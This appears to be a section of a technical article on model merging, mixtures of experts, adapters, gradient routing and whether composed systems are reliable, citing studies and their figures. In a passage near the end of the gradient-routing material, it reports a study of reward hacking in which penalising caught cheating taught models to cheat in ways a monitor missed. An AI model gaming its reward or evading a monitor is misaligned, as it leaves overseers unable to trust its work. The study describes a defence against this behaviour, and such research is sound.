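Independently trained networks usually have a high loss barrier between them. Frankle and colleagues found in 2019 that shared training can remove it. They trained one network for a while, then made two copies and continued training each with different random noise. If the shared phase was long enough, both copies ended in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. *Model Merging*, a conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, describes this experiment and a 2020 study in which pre-training on ImageNet consistently removed barriers between fine-tuned image models. Models fine-tuned from one foundation model share all of its pre-training, which is probably why averaging their weights often works.

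Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, use this property to improve performance on a single task. The developer fine-tunes many copies of a model on the same data with different settings and averages their weights. Wortsman and colleagues found that the most accurate weights often lay between those of the fine-tuned models. An older approach, the ensemble, runs every model on each question and combines their answers, so ten models need about ten times as much computation as one. A soup needs only as much computation as a single model, and it tends to perform well where the ensemble does.

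A shared basin does not fully explain how one set of weights can perform several tasks. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, and speculated that this keeps the vectors from interfering with each other. The vectors overlapped more when the tasks were related, such as recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing photographed digits.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) looked at the models' internal features instead, and found that adding two task vectors to a model produced roughly the sum of the features that each vector produced alone. The paper acknowledges that this does not yet explain why summed features should be good for both tasks.

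The learning rate used in fine-tuning also matters. Ilharco and colleagues found that a high learning rate hurt merged models more than the individual fine-tuned ones. A model that performs well on its own task may therefore merge poorly, and someone who downloads it may not know what learning rate its developer used.

### Matching the units of unrelated models

As in the stitching example, two independently trained networks can have the same hidden units in a different order. Suppose networks A and B both take an object's size and colour as numbers and correctly output three times the size plus the colour.

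| Network | Unit 1 reads | Unit 2 reads | Output weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Size | Colour | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| B | Colour | Size | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | Half of each | Half of each | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The averaged model gives the same output for both inputs, so it no longer distinguishes size from colour. Swapping B's two units and their output weights before averaging makes B identical to A, so the average is also identical to A.

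Real networks have far more possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that the units of ResNet-50, an image classifier, can be rearranged in about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ ways without changing what it computes. They describe three ways to find a good match between two networks:

1. Run both networks on the same data and pair units that respond similarly.
2. Compare the weights directly, improving the match one layer at a time until nothing changes. This needs no data and usually takes between seconds and a few minutes.
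3. Search for the order that gives the merged network the lowest loss. This worked best but took far more computing time.

After matching, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier but did not remove it. They suspect that wider networks would reduce it further. They also merged models trained on separate datasets. The merged model had a lower test loss than either original, but not higher accuracy.

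Matching has more basic limits. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering could connect, so whether matching works depends on the kind of solutions that ordinary training finds. Networks can also differ in ways that reordering can't correct, for example by computing the same feature in different layers. According to Raffel and colleagues, transformers also have continuous symmetries, so aligning them takes more than reordering their units.

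To merge more than two models, Git Re-Basin repeatedly aligns one model with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that before the models are aligned, this average may be a bad network, so aligning a model with it can be useless. The paper suggests merging models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

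### When models want opposite changes

Models from the same starting point don't have the ordering problem, but their task vectors can still conflict. Take two task vectors with three entries each:

*τA = (2, 0.1, −1)*
*τB = (1, −0.2, 2)*

Their mean is (1.5, −0.05, 0.5). The first weight increases, as both models needed. The third increases by 0.5, which suits neither model, because A needed a decrease of 1 and B an increase of 2.

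Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identify two kinds of interference. Small changes that barely matter to one model can dilute an important change from another, and changes with opposite signs can cancel. Their method, TIES, deals with both in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by setting its smallest entries to zero. If we remove one entry from each vector in the example, this leaves (2, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 2).
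2. Choose a sign for each weight by adding the remaining entries. The sums are 3, 0 and 1, so the first and third weights should increase.
3. Average only the nonzero entries that have the chosen sign. This gives (1.5, 0, 2).

The result is multiplied by *λ* and added to the base model. TIES has kept all of B's third change and discarded A's, so the third weight is now further from A's value than it was under the plain mean. If A's skill depended on that weight, TIES makes the merged model worse at that skill. The method relies on most changes being dispensable, and some evidence supports this. In tests on eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues kept only the largest 20% of the entries in each task vector, and performance was about as good as with the whole vector. But these large entries still conflicted, even between two models, and conflicts became more common as they added models.

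The table compares average accuracy on the tasks used for training. The multitask model was trained on the data from all the tasks together. The settings for task arithmetic and TIES were chosen using held-out data.

| Approach | T5-large (text) | ViT-L/14 (images) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| One multitask model | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 79.6 |
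| Task arithmetic | 73.3 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 76.9 | 86.0 |

TIES was the best merging method, but on text it still scored 11 points below ordinary multitask training. Its advantage also depended on having data for tuning. With preset settings on the smaller T5-base, TIES scored 69.7, below task arithmetic's 73.2.

DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced, sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability *p* and divides the remaining entries by 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.5, an entry of 2 becomes either 0 or 4, so its average stays 2. Engineers then combine the resulting vectors by task arithmetic or TIES.

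Other methods use data to estimate which weights matter. For each weight, Fisher merging gives more influence to the models whose predictions depend on it more strongly. RegMean computes a merged matrix whose outputs stay close to those of the original models. It weights each model's matrix by the covariance of the inputs to its layer, the same kind of statistic that ROME uses to limit side effects.

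### Larger models and more of them

Most of these methods were first shown to work on models with under a billion parameters. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with TIES on Google's PaLM-2 models with 1 to 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned specialist models for eight kinds of task, such as summarising and answering multiple-choice questions, and merged two to eight at a time. Half of the specialist models started from the plain pre-trained model and half from a version already trained to follow instructions.

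Merges based on the instruction-following model scored much higher than merges based on the plain model. A score of 1 means that a merged model did as well as each specialist on its own task. Among models with 8 billion parameters, scores for merges based on the plain model fell from 0.66 with two specialists to 0.39 with eight, while scores for merges based on the instruction-following model fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models also generally merged better, and at 64 billion parameters the instruction-following merges came close to the specialists.

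Merging helped more on kinds of task none of the specialists had trained on. Merging more than six specialists from the large instruction-following models produced models that did better on these tasks than a model trained on all the specialists' data together. At 64 billion parameters, the choice of merging method hardly mattered. Yadav and colleagues suggest that models this large have so much spare capacity that there is little conflict left to resolve.

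Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a formula that predicts the benefit of adding another model. They evaluated 10,866 merges, mostly of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned for nine fields of mathematics, science and programming. For a base model of size *N* and *k* merged specialists, the average loss closely followed:

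*loss = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)*

*L∞* is the level that the loss approaches as specialists are added, *A* determines how much the loss can fall, and *b* is a small correction. If *L∞* is 0.40, *A* is 0.18 and *b* is zero, the loss is 0.58 with one specialist, 0.49 with two, 0.46 with three and 0.42 with nine. The second specialist reduces the loss by 0.09, while the last six together reduce it by only 0.04. In the experiments, five specialists typically gave 85% of the improvement from all nine, and six gave 90%. The four merging methods differed by about 2% or less with eight specialists at 32 billion parameters.

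The formula has a simple statistical explanation. Each task vector is the group's average plus a deviation specific to its own model. Averaging *k* vectors keeps the group's average and reduces the variance of the deviation in proportion to 1/*k*. As *k* grows, the loss approaches that of a model changed by the group's average vector. That model may be worse at algebra than the algebra specialist.

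Wang and colleagues can forecast the whole curve from merges of one, two and four models. But the forecast predicts the average loss over many possible selections of specialists, not success at a task. Benchmark scores were much noisier and, on the Llama models tested, improved little after about three specialists. Wang and colleagues do not claim that benchmark scores follow the formula.

### Merging models found online

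Both studies mainly used specialists that researchers had trained for the purpose. A collection of models downloaded from the internet is less orderly, with overlapping or conflicting training. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. The researchers merged random selections and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks.

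On average, only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their own base model, which averaged 55.3% accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points each merging method gained or lost relative to the base.

| Method | Two models merged | Twelve models merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
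| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest method in the table, was the only one that reliably produced a gain on its own. Model Stock stays close to the base model when the fine-tuned versions disagree. TSV-Merge makes the main directions of change from different models perpendicular, and Iso-C makes all directions of the combined change equally strong. Both moved the weights much further from the base model than the other methods did, and Hitit and colleagues think this took the weights out of the base model's basin.

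The comparison is not entirely fair to TIES. Hitit and colleagues set its *λ* to 0.1 after searching for good settings, while the original recipe uses 1 when there is no tuning data. Such a small value leaves the merged model almost unchanged, so TIES could not gain or lose much.

They also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tuned version for three of the four base models. This claim is doubtful for the two Qwen models, because the version listed as best scores below the base model, although the paper reports that a quarter to a third of the versions score above it. The Llama results don't have this problem, but they are mixed. Merging all 12 versions beat the best one by 0.82 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and fell 0.58 points short for the 8-billion-parameter model.

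These results are compatible with those for PaLM-2 because the two studies tested different things. Yadav and colleagues mainly tested whether a merged model keeps the skills its specialists were trained to have, and they found that large models keep most of them. Hitit and colleagues found that merging a mixed collection of smaller models improved the base model's general performance by about one point.

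### Merging in released models

Several developers used merging in models they released in 2024 and 2025. Yadav and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, for which the developers merged versions of one model from different training stages, or trained with different data or settings. This is similar to a model soup, and the aim is to make the model more robust rather than to add new skills.

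Cohere used merging to combine skills in Command A, a model for businesses that supports 23 languages. Raffel and colleagues present Command A as a success for merging, citing results in which it matches or outperforms GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on business tasks. We can't tell from those comparisons how much merging contributed, because the models also differ in their data and the rest of their training. Aya Vision, a multilingual model that handles text and images, also used merging to combine abilities across the two.

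The clearest benefit of merging is that separate teams can train specialists at the same time, on different computers and without sharing their data. If one specialist improves, the developer can repeat the merge without retraining the others. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, extended this approach by merging repeatedly during training. Thirty providers contributed computers on three continents, and the computers exchanged updates only occasionally.

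Merging also lets a developer choose how to balance competing objectives after training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods for balancing objectives. In one, called rewarded soups, a developer trains one model for each objective, averages the models' parameters, and adjusts the balance by changing how much each model counts in the average. Testing 20 balances between two objectives then takes two training runs instead of 20.

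### Conflicts that nobody reads

None of these methods requires knowing what a weight does. TIES uses only the size and sign of each change, and DARE deletes changes at random. Fisher merging and RegMean use data, but only to measure how much a weight or an input matters.

In software development, a "merge conflict" arises if two contributors make incompatible changes to the code, as Raffel notes in Communications of the ACM. A programmer can read both versions and work out what each was for. But when two models change the same weight in opposite directions, an engineer sees only two numbers, such as −1 and 2, which don't show what either change does. The engineer has to merge the models and test the result to find out which skills it kept.

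## How are separately trained modules joined into one model?

Engineers can join separately trained modules by adding them to a frozen model's weights, training a router to choose among them, or linking two complete models with a small trained connection. Joined models do much better than the model they started from, and some come close to a model trained on all the data together. Removing a module cleanly is harder, and works best if the rest of the model stayed frozen while the module was trained.

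### Adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

*W′ = W + BA*

Suppose *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, *A* is 8 × 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 × 8, so together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as *W*. *A* reduces the layer's input to eight numbers, and *B* turns those into a change in the output. ROME's update has the same form at rank 1. Training changes only *A* and *B*, so removing *BA* restores the original model exactly.

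Someone with a library of adapters has to decide which ones to use for each input. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024) and *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) describe several ways:

- Uniform mixing gives every adapter the same weight, which amounts to averaging them.
- A task predictor is a classifier that estimates which adapter's task the input belongs to.
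- LoraHub searches for the best fixed mixture for one task.
- LoraRetriever ranks adapters by their similarity to the input and mixes the top few equally.
- Arrow finds the main direction along which each adapter acts, and favours adapters whose direction matches the current hidden state. It needs no training data, but its cost per token grows with the number of adapters.

When several adapters are mixed, it is hard to choose how strongly to apply each one. Suppose one of ten adapters would shift a layer's output by 4 on a French sentence, and the other nine would not change it. Averaging all ten reduces the shift to 0.4. Adding them at full strength keeps the shift at 4, but on another sentence all ten might shift the output at once. *Latent Merger* (2026) reports both problems for adapters that a second network generates from documents. Adding them at full strength became unstable as their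 number grew, and scaling them down weakened each one.

A joined model may also need to combine facts from two adapters. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to pause work on recycling adapters until they understand its limits, describes tests with two-hop questions in which each adapter had been trained on only one hop. For example, one might be trained on whom a person married and the other on where the spouse was born. Arrow generally did better than uniform mixing, so the choice of adapters matters, but a good choice doesn't guarantee that the model will chain the two facts.

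### Turning copies of a model into experts

Larger modules are usually joined as a mixture of experts. Each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small matrix called the router scores every expert for the current token, and the layer runs only the experts with the highest scores. If the top two score 2 and 1, the usual formula (softmax) weights their outputs by 0.73 and 0.27.

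Developers normally train the experts and the router together. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, trained the experts apart, in three steps:

1. Branch: make three copies of Llama-2 7B.
2. Train: continue training one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia, with no communication between them.
3. Mix: gather the feed-forward blocks of all three copies and of the original model as four experts in each layer. Average the attention layers and everything else. Then train the joined model briefly on all the data, so that the router learns to choose.

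The specialists had lost much of their general knowledge. The original Llama scored 58.5 on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, while the mathematics copy scored 37.1 and the code copy 29.9. The joined model recovered, averaging 41.0 on two knowledge benchmarks, compared with 37.4 for the original.

The whole procedure took 926 GPU-days. A mixture of experts trained jointly from the start took 1,007 GPU-days and reached almost the same average score, 47.3 compared with 47.9. The main advantage of separate training was therefore convenience, because the copies need no constant synchronisation and a crash stops only one of them. The joined model takes more compute to run, because it uses 11.1 billion parameters per token instead of 6.7 billion.

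An ablation supports keeping each expert whole. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues split the specialists' feed-forward blocks and built each expert from pieces of every specialist, the average score on a smaller set of tests fell from 34.7 to 22.2.

### Experts for data that nobody can share

The last step of Branch-Train-MiX requires everyone's data in one place, so hospitals that can't pool their records, for example, can't use it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes that step. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. Each data owner receives this model and builds a version with two experts, the public feed-forward block and a copy of it. The owner uses private data to train only the copy and its row of the router. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen.

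Every owner's expert learns to work beside the same public expert, which serves as an anchor. To join the experts, the developer puts them side by side and stacks their router rows into one matrix. No joint training is necessary, though a short round of router training on public text helps a little. With four experts and no extra router training, training beside the anchor raised the average score from 38.8 to 46.7.

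Shi and colleagues simulated the "private" collections using sources such as news, Reddit posts and code. The average score over 31 tasks was 42.4 for the public model and 52.4 for the model with all eight experts. They report a 41% improvement, but the increase between these averages is 24%, and the increase calculated from their four-expert results is 30%. The eight-expert model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

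### Experts for a model that is already a chatbot

The Allen Institute for AI led the work on FlexOlmo and has since tried, with its university partners, to extend the approach to models that have already learned to follow instructions. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that freezing the shared layers no longer worked. A tool-use expert has to learn new special tokens, and with the shared layers frozen it scored 20.3, barely above the untrained model. With the input and output layers unfrozen, it scored 46.4.

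Their method, BAR, therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage of training and averages them across the experts at the end. A developer can still replace one expert alone. Swapping in a better code expert raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category's score changed by more than 2 points. But changing the anchor requires retraining every expert. If each module came with a list of compatible model versions, as Raffel suggests, each expert's list would contain only the anchor it was trained with.

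The table compares average scores for the three designs. Each row uses different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Design | Starting model | Joined model | One model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | 40.7 | 47.9 | 44.5 as an ordinary model, 46.3 as a mixture of experts |
| FlexOlmo, four experts | 36.9 | 47.8 | 46.3 with equal computation and half the data, 51.5 with double the computation and all the data |
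| BAR | 31.3 | 49.1 | 47.8 with chat-stage training only, 50.5 with earlier training stages repeated too |

Keeping the parts separate thus reduces performance only slightly on average, at least for models of around 7 billion parameters. Averaging the weights of BAR's specialists instead, after they had trained heavily on different data, produced a nearly useless model that scored 6.5.

### Linking two frozen models

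The experts in all these designs come from the same starting model. *LLM Augmented LLMs* (2024) introduced CALM, which can join unrelated models. CALM freezes a large "anchor" model and a specialised "augmenting" model, and trains a few cross-attention parameters between them. At a linked layer, cross-attention compares the anchor's hidden state with the augmenting model's hidden states, averages those states with more weight on the most relevant ones, and adds the result to the anchor's hidden state. A small model trained on Welsh could thus give a larger one information about a Welsh sentence.

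The linked pair did markedly better than the anchor alone at translating languages with little training text, at reasoning, and at explaining and writing code. The drawback is that both models have to run. Linking changes neither model, so removing the link restores the original anchor, just as removing an adapter restores its base model.

### Does removing a module remove what it taught?

FlexOlmo has the clearest case for clean removal. If the developer skips the optional router training, only the news expert and its router row depend on the news collection. Deleting that expert and row leaves exactly the model that would have existed without the news owner. Router training weakens this guarantee slightly, because it uses public documents selected for their resemblance to each owner's data. For strict removal, the developer would have to repeat the router training afterward.

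The guarantee covers data, but people often want to remove an ability. Shi and colleagues tested removal on only the news expert. As they had hoped, news generation got worse and other tasks hardly changed. But the public model, which has no news expert, already scored 76.0 on news generation, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Removing a module can therefore leave much of the ability in the rest of the model.

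Before anyone removes an expert, its weights can also reveal some of its training text. Given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics collection, FlexOlmo reproduced the continuation almost word for word in 0.7% of cases. The rate was 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on that collection and 0.1% for a model not trained on it. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training methods with formal privacy guarantees.

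BAR can't guarantee that deleting an expert removes all of its influence, because the model's shared layers are an average over four specialists. Deleting the mathematics expert, for example, leaves a quarter of the changes that its training made to attention. For a similar design, *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) suggests keeping the average over all the original models unless perfect unlearning is needed, because the full average works better. If perfect unlearning is needed, engineers can update the average as they remove experts.

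### Deciding during training where knowledge goes

Training experts on separate collections works only if someone can sort the data by module. Gradient routing handles data that is mixed together in a single training run. The developer masks the gradients so that chosen examples can change only chosen weights (*Gradient Routing*, 2024).

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to make biology removable from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They reserved some attention heads and feed-forward units for biology and sorted the articles into three groups:

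- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- Articles labelled as something else ran with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learned to manage without them.
- Unlabelled articles could change everything.

After training, the reserved weights are permanently set to zero. Another option is to filter biology articles out of the training data, but then the whole model learns some biology from every article the filter misses. With gradient routing, unlabelled biology articles mostly changed the reserved weights, perhaps because those weights were already active on such text, so setting them to zero also removed what the model had learned from those articles.

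Reaching the same level of general knowledge took about 6% more computation. The removal was hard to undo. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data needed. It took only 13 million after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a less successful attempt, which masked gradients to confine memorised passages to chosen neurons. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before those neurons were removed, and it became more sensitive to losing them as training went on. The experiment confined repeated passages instead of a topic and used a different masking scheme, so it doesn't flatly contradict the earlier result. But it does show that restricting where a model stores something can damage the model.

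Two 2026 projects add parts to a model and confine some of its learning to them. One of them, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, attaches small modules to every feed-forward block and uses the data's labels to decide which module learns from which text. An operator can then switch modules on or off, so one model approximates five models trained on differently filtered data.

Ward and Hu (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task. Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Ward and Hu instead used the flagged examples to train only a set of extra neurons, which they deleted afterwards. In models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, this reduced or stopped the cheating and kept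 the improvement on the real task.

### Moving knowledge that is already there

Gradient routing has to start before the model learns the material. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move hazardous knowledge within trained mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does. It then continues training with masks much like those of Shilov and colleagues, and aims to make hazardous knowledge gather in the new experts and fade from the old ones.

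For a model called Intern-S2, the measure was a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% |
| After moving the knowledge | 79.4% |
| After deleting as many randomly chosen original experts instead | 78.9% |
| After deleting the new experts | 64.3% |
| After a further clean-up with RMU | 29.6% |

The new experts clearly matter more than random ones, but they don't hold the only copy of the knowledge. Deleting them lowered the score by only 15 points, while cleaning up the remaining weights lowered it by 35. On Qwen3.5, the new experts did hold enough to restore the knowledge, since putting them back into the cleaned model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

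Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survives later training. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, Qwen3.5 with REX rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the version treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, they fine-tuned the REX model with the hazardous experts attached, so that those experts could absorb any relearning, and deleted them afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so this comparison can't show how quickly the knowledge would return if they fine-tuned it.

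### Do experts match topics that people recognise?

*Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) calls the parts of a model "bricks" and divides them by origin. Customized bricks are modules that developers build after pre-training, such as an adapter or a FlexOlmo expert. Emergent bricks form during pre-training without anyone assigning them a function. The paper lists four operations for both kinds: routing to bricks, combining them, growing new ones and updating old ones. The developer of a customized brick at least knows what it was trained on, but someone has to find out what an emergent brick does.

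The experts in an ordinary mixture are emergent bricks, and the name "expert" is misleading. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts that processed them and got categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that each expert handles a scattered set of very narrow topics, much as a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

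Automated labels for experts can be inaccurate. In one example from *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a language model labelled an expert as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming", but the expert mostly handled ordinary action verbs, and the label scored 0.18 out of 1 for accuracy. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), nobody should expect routing to follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for it.

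EMO adds something close to such an objective without specifying any topics. During training, the router picks a pool of experts for each document and sends every token in the document only to experts in that pool. Since a document usually covers one subject, experts in the same pool come to specialize in the same subjects. The resulting groups matched categories such as health, news reporting and US politics.

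This made it possible to use part of the model alone. EMO has 128 experts in each layer. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 32 most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with more than 10 for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. With 16 experts, it fell by about 3 points for EMO and 15 for the ordinary model. Wang and colleagues describe the full EMO model as equal to the ordinary one, though it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five groups of benchmarks.

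These tests show that the experts kept for biology are enough to handle biology, but not that a model without them would know no biology, which is what someone removing a dangerous subject needs. A small experiment in *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) suggests that some knowledge might remain. Removing an expert that an ordinary mixture-of-experts model had chosen for a concept didn't reliably hurt the model's handling of that concept more than removing a comparable expert, perhaps because the other experts compensated.

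An expert trained on one subject can end up being used for another. In Branch-Train-MiX, the router hardly used the code expert when training had no term to spread the work evenly among the experts. Adding that term made the code expert dominant for mathematics as well as code.

### Inputs that fit no module

A typical router always selects a fixed number of experts and weights them based only on the differences between their scores. Scores of 5.10 and 5.05 give weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and so do scores of 0.10 and 0.05. An input that suits both experts very well can therefore produce the same weights as an input that suits neither.

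FlexOlmo lowers every private expert's score by a set amount so that unclear cases go to the public expert. If the public expert scores 1.0, the news expert scores 1.3 and the reduction is 0.5, the news expert's score drops to 0.8 and the public expert ranks first. But the eight-expert model runs four experts for each token, so at least three private experts still contribute.

Including the original model as a generalist expert helps in some cases. Branch-Train-MiX had no specialist for common-sense reasoning, so its router relied on the mathematics expert and the original Llama for those questions. Its score of 63.5 was about the same as the original's 63.3. BAR kept its original chatbot as a frozen expert, yet the chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 as specialists were added. Since the chatbot's own weights hadn't changed, either the router sent chat to the wrong experts or the changed attention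 layers no longer worked well with that expert.

BAR's router also seems to miss experts that suit the task. A model with only the original expert and the mathematics expert scored 55.8 on mathematics. The five-expert model scored 56.2 with all its experts running, but 23.4 when the router could pick only two, apparently because it often failed to pick the mathematics expert. Morrison and colleagues had to run four of the five experts to get nearly the full score, which loses most of the reduction in computation that a router is supposed to provide.

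## Is a composed system more reliable than its parts?

A composed system can be much more or much less reliable than its parts. This depends on whether it needs every part to work or only most of them, and on whether the parts fail on the same inputs. Language models often make the same mistakes, and one fix to a model can undo another. For large models, nobody can yet prove that parts that work separately will also work together.

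### Chains and votes

Suppose three parts each succeed on 95% of inputs and fail independently. In a chain, the system needs all three. For example, one model might transcribe a recording, another translate the transcript and a third summarise the translation. The chain succeeds 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time. If the three parts instead answer the same question and the system takes a majority vote, it fails only when at least two of them fail. Its success rate is

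*0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 99.3%*

Now suppose that all three parts fail on the same 4% of inputs and that their other failures are independent. Each part still succeeds 95% of the time, so it fails on about 1% of the remaining inputs. The vote is then right about 96.0% of the time, barely better than one part. The chain becomes more reliable, because fewer inputs cause any part to fail when the parts' failures overlap.

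| Arrangement | All failures independent | Shared failures on 4% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One part | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Chain of three | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| Majority vote of three | 99.3% | 96.0% |

This calculation treats any two failures as a lost vote. If a question has several possible wrong answers, two failing parts may give different ones, leaving no majority, and the system can then refer the question to a person. If they give the same wrong answer, they outvote the part that was right.

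### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each picked a wrong option at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with an expected 12.7%.

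Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. If more accurate models still tend to agree more, today's stronger models are no more independent than these older ones.

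Some of the agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option can be more plausible than the others. An answer key can also be wrong, in which case two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. That would affect accurate models most, so it could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. The measure also leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, so it doesn't provide the missing number in the calculation above.

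*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlation directly, using forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The errors of each pair had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data hardly changed this. If three forecasts have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of *r*, averaging them multiplies that size by

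*√((1 + 2r) / 3)*

With *r* = 0.77, this is 0.92, so consulting all three models reduces the typical error by only 8%. The paper gives 0.1–0.3 as the usual range of *r* for human forecasters. At *r* = 0.2, the reduction would be 32%.

The comparison with people is rough, because the human range comes from earlier research and may be based on easier or harder questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something very unlikely happens.

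Many systems have one model check another instead of taking a vote, but shared mistakes weaken this approach too. Kim and colleagues tested it by making one model the judge and treating its answers as the answer key for the rest. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each judge against known answers for each model it grades.

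They also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% is not necessarily all error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is much less likely to get an interview through another than the number of firms suggests.

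### Do fixes combine?

Someone who maintains a model may want to correct some facts, remove hazardous knowledge and compress the model to run on cheaper hardware. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2025) tested 417 combinations of such changes, mainly on Llama-3 8B. It covered three methods for editing facts, three for unlearning and four for compression. Two of the compression methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, prune the model by setting some weights to zero. The other two, GPTQ and AWQ, quantize it by storing each weight in fewer bits.

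Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied each pair of changes in both orders and computed two scores. Order-free error is how far the better order falls short of a perfect result, and order sensitivity is the gap between the two orders. (The printed formula for order-free error uses the worse order, but under that formula some of the published figures would imply a score above 100% for the better order.) Together, the scores show how many edits survived in each order. The table gives examples for batches of 50 edits, with a quarter of the weights pruned or each weight stored in 4 bits. Gradient difference is an unlearning method that trains a model to do badly on unwanted text and normally on other text.

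| Editing method | Combined with | Edit success, better order | Edit success, worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Pruning (SparseGPT) | 91% | 87% |
| MEMIT | Pruning (Wanda) | 95% | 71% |
| MEMIT | Quantization (AWQ) | 93% | 92% |
| Fine-tuning | Quantization (GPTQ) | 79% | 43% |
| LoRA | Quantization (GPTQ) | 58% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning | Unlearning (RMU) | 100% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning | Unlearning (gradient difference) | 99% | 32% |

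Whether it is better to compress or edit a model first depends on the compression method. Compressing first was generally better with pruning and also better with AWQ, but editing first was better with GPTQ. "Compressing first" usually meant compressing the model, decompressing it for the edit and then compressing it again, so the edits had to survive compression in either order.

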